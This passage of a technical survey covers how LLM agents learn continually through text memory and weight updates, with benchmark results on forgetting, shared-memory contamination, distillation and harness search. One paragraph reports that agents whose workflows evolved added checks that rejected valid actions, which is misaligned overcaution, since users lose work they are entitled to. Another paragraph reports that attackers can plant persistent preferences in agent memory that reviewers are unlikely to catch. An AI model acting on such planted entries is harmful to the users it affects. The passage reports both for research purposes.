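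The rule also depends on the judge that scores the results. In the table, the strict judge compares each answer with the correct one, and the coarse judge is a language model. Scores are success rates in percent.

| Agent | Strict judge, no deletion | Strict judge, deletion | Coarse judge, no deletion | Coarse judge, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 38.9 | 42.7 | 31.4 | 32.0 |
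| Driving | 50.9 | 51.8 | 37.0 | 34.0 |
| Network intrusion | 63.3 | 67.7 | 60.7 | 53.1 |

Deletion helped all three agents with the strict judge but hurt two of them with the coarse judge, because its mistakes removed useful entries. Systems without reliable feedback are therefore less able to remove bad entries from their own memory, though they are also the most likely to accumulate them.

A useful entry can also go unused because newer entries outrank it in every search. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

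### Losing earlier abilities

In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that keep adapting to new tasks get worse at old ones. In one test, a memory in the style of Dynamic Cheatsheet learned from three areas of mathematics and then from geometry. Average accuracy on the first three areas fell from 83.9 to 81.6 percent. When the system protected entries that had repeatedly proved useful, accuracy ended at 83.3 percent. These differences are small and come from a single random seed, so they are weak evidence of forgetting. The main risk of protecting proven entries is that they can become outdated, as the cents note would after a price migration, and the test couldn't show this because none of its facts changed.

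The losses were clearer in an agent that rewrote its own workflow, the sequence of model calls and checks it follows. As it adapted to complex customer-service tasks, it kept adding checks, some of which rejected valid actions. With GPT-5.1, the resulting workflow succeeded on 41.8 percent of simple tasks, compared with 52.8 percent for a workflow that had to keep the original's core behaviour.

For weights, Yu and colleagues derive how much a new lesson damages an old one. Suppose the current weights are the best nearby choice for the old tasks, so the gradient of the old loss is zero. A step of size η along the new task's gradient g then raises the old loss by about

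½η² gᵀHg

where H is the curvature of the old loss, meaning how sharply it rises when each weight moves. Take two weights with curvatures of 100 and 1, a gradient of 1 for each and η = 0.1. Moving the first weight adds 0.5 to the old loss and moving the second adds 0.005. Most of the damage can therefore come from a few sensitive weights, and a penalty on moving those weights prevents much of it. Krause and colleagues' pull towards the original weights in dynamic evaluation works in a similar way.

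With the penalty, two small models trained in turn on anatomy, biochemistry and dental questions scored only 0.1 to 1.4 points higher. The paper applies the same account to text memories, but this is only an analogy, since notes have no gradient or curvature.

A model can score lower after training even if it still has the knowledge being tested. Hou and colleagues describe work in which part of the drop after sequential training was recoverable, because the model had kept the knowledge but stopped applying it to the task. Similarly, Saka's model lost GSM8K points partly because it stopped using the answer format. Hou and colleagues also survey work that found sequential training weakened instruction following and safety training, which a test of knowledge would not detect.

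### When users share a memory

A lesson that is right for one user can be wrong for another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database whose users share an agent. One user asks for last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. A later user who means the calendar year asks the same question and gets 2 instead of the correct answer, 0.

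The researchers wrote 34 such conventions and paired each with related tasks that GPT-4o could otherwise do. The conventions changed between 57 and 71 percent of the later runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers designed each convention to cause an error and chose tasks it was likely to affect, so these figures don't estimate how often such errors happen in deployment. They do show that the agent rarely checked whether a stored convention applied to the person asking.

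Yang and colleagues then had a language model strip personal conventions from each exchange before storing it. In a shared chat workspace, this cut contamination from 57 to 6 percent. On the two hospital datasets, contamination fell only from 60 to 41 percent and from 71 to 33 percent. The memory for these datasets also contained the code that had answered each question. The cleaning removed the sentence about rounding costs but left the rounding in the code. On one of these datasets, 98 percent of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers with no error message.

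Private information can leak in the same way when one search covers everyone's entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three measures prevented the leak. The measures were keeping separate stores, filtering the search by owner, and checking who owned the results. They don't solve the hospital team's problem, because the team shares its memory on purpose. Its entries must record when they apply as well as who wrote them. An adapter trained on everyone's questions has no owner field to filter on, so keeping users apart means training a separate adapter for each.

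An attacker can also plant an entry, which then spreads like an accidental error and may affect other users long after the attacker has left. Planted facts may be easier to undo than planted preferences. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which covers 20 models, reports that planted facts tended to correct themselves when they contradicted a model's own knowledge, while planted preferences and personas persisted. A reviewer is also less likely to notice a planted preference, because it isn't true or false.

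### What each remedy leaves behind

| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an entry | That text | Entries derived from it, attempts it influenced, saved code |
| Restore an earlier version of the memory | Everything written since | Errors older than that version |
| Reset the weights after each document | All learning from the document | Notes the model wrote while adapted |
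| Roll back an adapter | All training since the checkpoint | Earlier errors, and attempts the adapter produced |
| Drop the adapter | All of its training | Notes and attempts, as above |
| Test before accepting an update | Updates that fail the tests | Damage the tests don't cover |

To delete the cents note properly, the operator has to find every attempt that had the note in its prompt, then find every entry the curator wrote from those attempts, and check each entry along with any saved code. This is possible only if the system recorded what was in each prompt. Wang and colleagues define descent in this way and point out that deleting only the original note leaves its descendants and the stored attempts unchanged.

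Tracing works best when each prompt contains only a few entries. A system like ACE puts the whole list in every prompt, so tracing a mistake would lead to every entry added after it. It is then more practical to restore the version from before the mistake and review the later additions one by one. This takes work, but it is possible because each addition is a separate piece of text.

Weight updates can't be separated in this way, because each one depends on those before it. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and each lesson moves it halfway to a target. A wrong lesson with a target of 10 moves it to 5, and a correct lesson with a target of 2 then moves it to 3.5. Subtracting the wrong lesson's step of 5 gives −1.5, but the weight would have been 1 without the wrong lesson. Removing that lesson exactly means returning to the checkpoint before it and training again on what followed. In reinforcement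 learning even that may not be enough, because the wrong lesson influenced the later attempts that the model would train on again.

Adapters simplify the cruder ways of undoing errors. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, provided that nobody has merged the two, but it discards the useful changes along with the bad ones. An operator who trains a separate adapter for each customer or each week loses less with each removal, but has more adapters to choose between and keep compatible. The most thorough version is to reset after each document, as Rannen-Triki and colleagues did between books.

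None of these fixes to the weights corrects text that the adapted model has already written. If an agent with a faulty adapter saved its chair-price query to a text memory, the mistake can pass from there to the next agent and into the next round of training.

### Testing before accepting an update

Instead of undoing a bad update later, an operator can reject it before it is adopted. The operator runs the old and new versions on a fixed set of unrelated tasks and accepts the update only if the scores do not drop. The same check works for a memory and an adapter. The tasks should cover answer formats, instruction following and refusals as well as knowledge.

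Detecting a small loss in accuracy takes many test questions. If both versions of the model are right about 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, it takes about 3,200 questions for a two-point loss to reach two standard errors. Comparing the two versions' answers question by question usually takes fewer. Either way, an operator can't run such a test after every gradient step, but can run it once a night.

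If each update is accepted as long as it scores no more than one point below the previous version, ten updates can lower the score by ten points. Comparing every candidate with the original model as well reveals this gradual decline.

### Can people audit a text memory by reading it?

Text memory has an advantage here because a person can find the cents note, see that it lacks a category and fix it. But reading an entry is a much less reliable way to tell what it will do. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review new skills before an agent stored them. On WebShop, this raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored skills from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. When the researchers gave the same approved skills to an agent that normally wrote its guidance afresh, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

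In another test, an agent completed 40 percent of 30 AppWorld tasks with correct skills, 23 percent with no skills and 20 percent with deliberately wrong ones. A reader could have told the correct skills from the wrong ones, but probably wouldn't have guessed that the agent would complete only about one task fewer with wrong skills than with none.

The direct way to measure an entry's effect is to run the same tasks with and without it. Zhang and colleagues did this with a shopping memory and found that the success rate rose when they removed one workflow, which had led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying. This test can mislead when entries overlap. Once the curator has written the broader note about cents, deleting the original may change no answers, so the original will look harmless. The auditor has to remove all the related entries together.

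*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates four questions an audit should answer: whether the system still holds a piece of information, whether it can retrieve it, whether the agent uses it, and whether using it changes the result. With a text memory, an operator can answer the first two by searching the store and the prompt logs. The last two require experiments, as they do for an adapter. An operator can compare results with the whole adapter on and off, but can't switch off only the part that learned about cents.

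## Combining memory with weight updates

An agent can use both text memory and weight updates. Replay with GRPO, in which the agent kept both its past attempts and its adapter to the end, had the highest average in the comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues, at 51.6 percent. Another way to combine the two methods is for the agent to write down what it learns and for later training to move those lessons into the weights, which frees the space they took up in the prompt.

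### Context distillation

Context distillation is the standard way to move a text into a model's weights. The same model serves as the teacher, with the text in its context, and as the student, without it. Training brings the student's output probabilities closer to the teacher's. In the database example, the teacher reads the notes about cents and dollars and writes a correct query, and the student learns to write the same query from the question alone. Saka used this method to teach a model to apply a rule that was no longer in its prompt.

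If c is the text, x a practice question and y the teacher's answer, the loss is

L = Σₜ KL( π_T(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

averaged over the practice questions. The teacher π_T stays fixed while the student's weights θ change. The loss reaches zero when the student's probabilities without the text equal the teacher's with it. The method needs practice questions but no correct answers.

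In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) tested context distillation on writing SQL. With four solved examples in its prompt, the teacher got 27.7 percent of queries right. The student, with no examples in its prompt, improved from 0.3 to 22.1 percent after distillation. Training directly on the same four examples gave only 13.4 percent, probably because the teacher could use those examples to answer many new practice questions, which gave the student much more to learn from.

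The choice of practice questions affects what the student learns. Snell and colleagues trained a model to link four tasks to four numbers, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When the practice for each task used only that task's kind of text, the model mostly ignored the number, scoring 68 percent with the right number and 61 percent with a wrong one. When they mixed the texts across tasks, it scored 70 percent with the right number and 16 percent with a wrong one. The practice for the notes about prices should therefore cover Office Products as well as Electronics, or the student may learn to divide every price by 100.

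The student also copies the teacher's mistakes. If a note contains the false claim that all prices are in cents, successful distillation produces a student that makes the same error without the note. Snell and colleagues therefore treat the teacher's score as a general upper bound on the student's, except when the student learns from several teachers with different texts, because it can then combine lessons that would not all fit in one prompt.

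### Training on the student's own answers

The loss above trains the student only on answers that the teacher wrote. Once deployed, the student has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that the student then encounters partial answers that the teacher rarely produces and that training never covered. For example, the student might begin a query with the wrong table, which a teacher with good notes would not do.

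Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the practice answers, without the text. The teacher then reads the text and goes through the student's answer, giving its own probabilities at each position. The loss becomes

L = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_T(· | c, x, y₍<t₎) )

where y is now the student's answer. (Ye and colleagues also divide by its length.) This is SDPO's loss with a text memory in place of feedback on a single attempt.

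The two distributions have also swapped places in the loss, which matters when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher gives 49 percent each to two good continuations and 2 percent to a bad one. A decisive student gives 96 percent to one good continuation and 2 percent to each of the others, while a vague student gives a third to each. The original loss is lower for the vague student (0.32, compared with 1.24 for the decisive one), even though the vague student picks the bad continuation a third of the time. The reversed loss is lower for the decisive student (0.58, compared with 0.68 for the vague one).

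Ye and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, two text games and medical questions. For mathematics and the games, the model wrote lessons from its own attempts, and the researchers picked the set that worked best on separate problems. For the medical questions, they used a prompt from another group's optimiser. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | No text | Text in the prompt | Original distillation | On the student's own answers |
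|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |

In every row, the students beat the model that had the text in its prompt, which seems to break the upper bound. Part of the lead on mathematics and the games arises because the researchers saved a version of the model every two training steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy. That could easily account for a point or two in mathematics, but probably not for the ten points on medical questions. Ye and colleagues point out that the student was also given practice questions that the prompted model never received. The student may also learn to give the teacher's most frequent answer, and so avoid some of the teacher's occasional errors.

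Distilling a better text still produces a better student model. On Frozen Lake, students trained on randomly chosen sets of lessons averaged 26.5 percent, while the student trained on the best set scored 38.3 percent, so it makes sense to test a memory in the prompt before distilling it.

Distillation can also help a small model that can't use the notes directly. Putting lessons written by Qwen3-8B into the prompts of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B could lower their accuracy. Both smaller models improved when Qwen3-8B kept the lessons in its own context and acted as their teacher. The teacher has to stay fixed. Accuracy on Sokoban was 53.9 percent with a fixed teacher and 18.8 percent when the teacher changed along with the student.

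### Repeating the cycle

A single round of distillation covers only what the agent has learned so far. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) alternates between extracting lessons from experience and consolidating them in the weights, using the same loss on the student's own answers. In outline, one round works like this:

1. The deployed model attempts tasks, and the system keeps a record of the attempts.
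2. A model turns the record into a list of general lessons.
3. Distillation trains the model to act on the lessons without reading them.
4. The updated model goes back to work, and its new attempts supply the next round.

A wrong lesson can carry over into later rounds, so an operator should keep the lesson lists after training to trace it.

SEAL, a method from 2025, trains a model to write better training data for itself. The model reads a new text or a few examples and writes data based on them, such as a list of statements that follow from the text. The system trains the model's weights on this data and tests the result. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kind of data that led to good test results. Scoring each piece of data requires a training run and a test, so the method takes a lot of compute to use during deployment.

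### Adapters that change during a task

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, describe TMEM, a system that uses weight updates to free up an agent's context in the middle of a task. When the working context passes a set length, the model writes question-and-answer pairs about what has happened so far. The system trains a small LoRA adapter on these pairs for five passes, then clears the context. The agent continues with the adapter but none of the earlier text. The adapter keeps accumulating lessons until the task ends.

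TMEM was tested on LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions about long chat histories. The F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Memory, Qwen3-8B | F1 | Exact answers, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Current context only | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Running summary | 31.7 | 17.4 |
| Retrieved text | 29.0 | 18.4 |
| TMEM | 41.9 | 25.4 |

TMEM's lead was much smaller on a search task, where Qwen3-8B scored 26.4 with TMEM and 25.4 with retrieved text. Even on the chat histories, about three-quarters of the answers with TMEM were not exact, so the adapter is far from a complete record of them.

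The form of the training data strongly affected the results. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 10.4 when trained on the raw conversation, 35.4 when trained on a summary, and 41.2 when trained on question-and-answer pairs. This agrees with Back and colleagues' finding that adapters learn more from questions and answers than from raw text. But it also makes the comparison with text memory harder to interpret, because the baselines never had these pairs. Testing a system that stored the same pairs as text and searched them would show whether the weights themselves gave any advantage.

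TMEM took 6.6 seconds per task on LongMemEval-S, compared with 5.1 for the summary system and 15.3 for the retrieval system, but it used nearly twice as much GPU memory as either. As in SEAL, reinforcement learning can improve the training data. When Ren and colleagues rewarded the model for its final answers, TMEM's F1 on LongMemEval-S rose by another 4.9 points, compared with about 3.3 for the summary and retrieval systems after the same kind of training.

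*TIMA* (Sui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) freezes the main model's weights and updates a smaller model beside it. At every turn, the smaller model converts the task and the latest exchange into eight vectors, which go into the main model's input like extra tokens. After the turn, a gradient step changes the smaller model so that its vectors would have made the main model's reasoning and action more probable. The system keeps a bank of these smaller models and, for a new task, picks the one whose past tasks are most similar.

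On six benchmarks of mathematics, code and question answering, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.4 percent without a memory and 61.3 percent with TIMA. Sui and colleagues had prepared the modules on 300 successful attempts per benchmark, and most of the gain remained when they switched off updates during the test, with an average of 56.9 percent.

TIMA's updates don't use a reward, so they reinforce whatever the agent did, right or wrong. To limit the damage, the system skips turns on which the main model was uncertain, but this doesn't filter out confident mistakes. With this filter, accuracy on one block of HotpotQA questions fell from 45.6 to 43.7 percent after four further blocks of updates. Without it, accuracy fell from 44.7 to 36.9 percent.

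### Trained caches for long texts

Some texts, such as a manual or a legal code, stay the same for thousands of queries. Cartridges, a method from 2025, replaces such a text with a compact cache trained by gradient descent. This cache holds far fewer keys and values than a standard one, which stores a key and a value for every token of the text. The model first generates practice conversations about the text. Context distillation then adjusts the cache until the model answers with it much as it would with the full text.

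The model's weights don't change, and an operator can load or remove the cache like a file. In this respect, the cache is closer to a very compressed prompt than to an adapter. It is also a form of trained prefix, so the limits that Petrov and colleagues derived for prefixes apply to it.

Training a cache for each new text takes time. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) avoids most of this by training a separate network that reads a document and produces an adapter for it. The paper suggests that permanent instructions, such as safety prompts, are good candidates for moving into the weights. A price list that changes every week would be a poor candidate, because each change would need a new adapter or cache.

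### Improving the prompt and the weights together

Distillation moves lessons from text to weights. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, instead let both improve side by side. Their method, Fast-Slow Training (FST), combines GEPA with reinforcement learning similar to GRPO. They call the prompts "fast weights", although these are ordinary text. In its main form, FST repeats three steps:

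1. GEPA tests prompts with the current model and keeps up to eight that do well on different problems. GPT-5.2 proposes the edits.
2. The model attempts each training problem under all of these prompts. The system compares every attempt with the average for that problem and updates the weights.
3. After six such updates, GEPA revises the prompts for the changed model.

Mixing prompts in one group makes it less likely that every attempt fails, which would leave the group with no gradient. On an artificial path-finding task that the model almost never solved, reinforcement learning alone made no visible progress for about 250 steps, while FST started to improve after about 50.

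Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B. On HoVer-hard, where the model has to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim, the original model scored 2.6 percent. GEPA alone raised this to 10.1 percent, reinforcement learning alone to 19.7 and FST to 22.9. Optimising the prompt once and then training the weights with that prompt fixed gave 19.3 percent, no better than training without it. On CodeIO, where the model predicts what a program will return, the fixed prompt gave 41.5 percent, reinforcement learning alone 41.4 and FST 43.7. FST's advantage therefore came from revising the prompt as the model changed.

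FST also reached the best score of reinforcement learning alone with 51 percent fewer attempts on HoVer-hard and CodeIO and 16 percent fewer on mathematics, even counting the attempts that GEPA used. When training switched from HoVer to CodeIO after 200 steps, FST reached 39.8 percent on CodeIO within the next 200, while reinforcement learning alone never got above 21.1 percent.

### What remains without the prompt

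Tiwari and colleagues also tested the trained weights without the prompts used in training. The table gives accuracy in percent. The HoVer-hard scores differ slightly from those above because the evaluation was different.

| Weights | Prompt | HoVer-hard | CodeIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | Original | 16.4 | 38.1 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Optimised afterwards | 19.3 | 39.3 |
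| FST | Original | 11.6 | 25.1 |
| FST | Its own evolved prompt | 21.2 | 43.1 |

FST is best with its prompt, but without it FST is clearly worse than reinforcement learning. On CodeIO, removing the prompt lowers the score almost to the original model's 22.8 percent in the earlier comparison. On mathematics, however, the weights alone raise the score from 20.0 to 47.2 percent, and the prompt adds almost nothing. The researchers attribute this to the model used for mathematics, which is worse at following instructions.

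Anyone using FST has to treat the prompt and the weights as a pair. Even replacing the evolved prompt with one optimised for the original model lowered the HoVer-hard score from 21.2 to 17.9 percent. A later prompt revision could also undo part of the training.

These results also affect how to interpret another of FST's advantages. At the same score, its weights stayed closer to the original model than those from reinforcement learning alone, by up to 70 percent on the paper's measure. This is less impressive if the weights stayed close because they had learned less of the task. But their closeness doesn't fully explain how well FST learns later tasks. On mathematics, nearly all of the gain was in FST's weights, which had moved about as far as those from reinforcement learning alone at the same score. The FST model could still learn HoVer-hard afterwards, while the HoVer-hard score of the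 model trained with reinforcement learning alone fell to almost zero.

Tiwari and colleagues tested on HoVer whether distillation could move the evolved prompt into the weights. They used the prompted model as a fixed teacher and trained the student on its own answers. The student did better than the original model with an optimised prompt, but levelled off well below FST. Copying a teacher gives the student no signal that a different answer would earn a higher reward.

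### Changing the code around the model

An agent's harness is the code that controls what enters the context, how tools work and when the agent stops. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the model's weights and rewriting this code. In each training phase, the model learns from its own successful attempts. In each search phase, Claude Opus 4.7 reads records of past attempts and writes new versions of the harness. The system then tests these versions on 256 tasks and chooses the best.

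The experiments used Qwen3.5 models with two billion weights, or four billion for chess. The third row shows a version of FST that uses WHALE's training and search methods but can change only the prompts. Scores are in percent.

| What changes | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness only | 38.3 | 0.4 | 19.8 |
| Weights only | 38.3 | 15.4 | 22.2 |
| Prompts and weights | 35.3 | 17.9 | 25.7 |
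| Harness and weights (WHALE) | 48.3 | 24.8 | 29.8 |

Each score is the best that a run achieved on the test set, so all of them are somewhat too high. The mathematics test has only 60 problems. The starting harness for search questions returned one passage of at most 200 tokens and stopped after two turns, so some of the gain came from fixing limits that a competent developer might have fixed at the start.

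The mathematics results show how the benefit of changing the harness can depend on training the model. The untrained model wrote such long answers that about 96 percent hit the length limit, and no harness could correct this. After a little training, one round of harness search raised the share of answers with a readable final result from 0.8 to 4.4 percent. Harness search without training used ten times as many attempts and raised this share from zero to 0.6 percent.

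Short phases also worked better than doing all the training first and then all the searching. That order scored 43.0 percent on search questions and 15.6 percent on mathematics. Kim and colleagues explain that a long phase fits the weights too closely to a harness that is about to change. This agrees with FST's result for a prompt optimised only once.

FST and WHALE both trained on thousands of practice problems before the test. They show that text and weights can improve together, but not how well this would work on a short stream of tasks where each one counts towards the score.

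### What a black-box user can do

Someone who uses a model through a black-box API can't distil a memory into that model. But they can build the memory there and train a smaller open model on it, where the provider's terms allow. In the database example, this would take four steps:

1. The operator runs the API model with a text memory and records each question, query, database reply and verdict.
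2. The operator tests the notes and removes those that don't help.
3. The API model answers a wide range of practice questions with the notes in its prompt. The operator keeps the answers that pass a check and trains the open model on them without the notes.
4. The operator compares the trained model with the same open model reading the notes, using new questions.

The third step is ordinary fine-tuning on text, so it needs no probabilities from the API. Its weakness is that the student practises only on the teacher's answers. Training on the student's own answers requires the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which an API that returns only text can't provide. A larger open model can replace the API model as the teacher, with the API model's notes in its prompt. The operator should first check that the notes help this new teacher, because Ye and colleagues found that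 one model's lessons can make another perform worse.

If the API's terms forbid training on the model's outputs, they probably cover its notes as well as its answers. The database replies and the grader's verdicts don't come from that model. An open model can make its own attempts at the same questions, write its own notes and learn from the attempts that pass.

The API model can meanwhile keep handling the hardest questions with the text memory in its prompt, but the two systems may then disagree. If a migration changes Electronics prices to dollars, a corrected note takes effect at the next query, but the smaller model keeps dividing by 100 until someone retrains it. The open questions for hybrid systems in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* include which store should prevail in a conflict and when a lesson should move from one to the other. For this database, the operator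 could train the smaller model to look up the unit before using any price, and keep the units in the notes.
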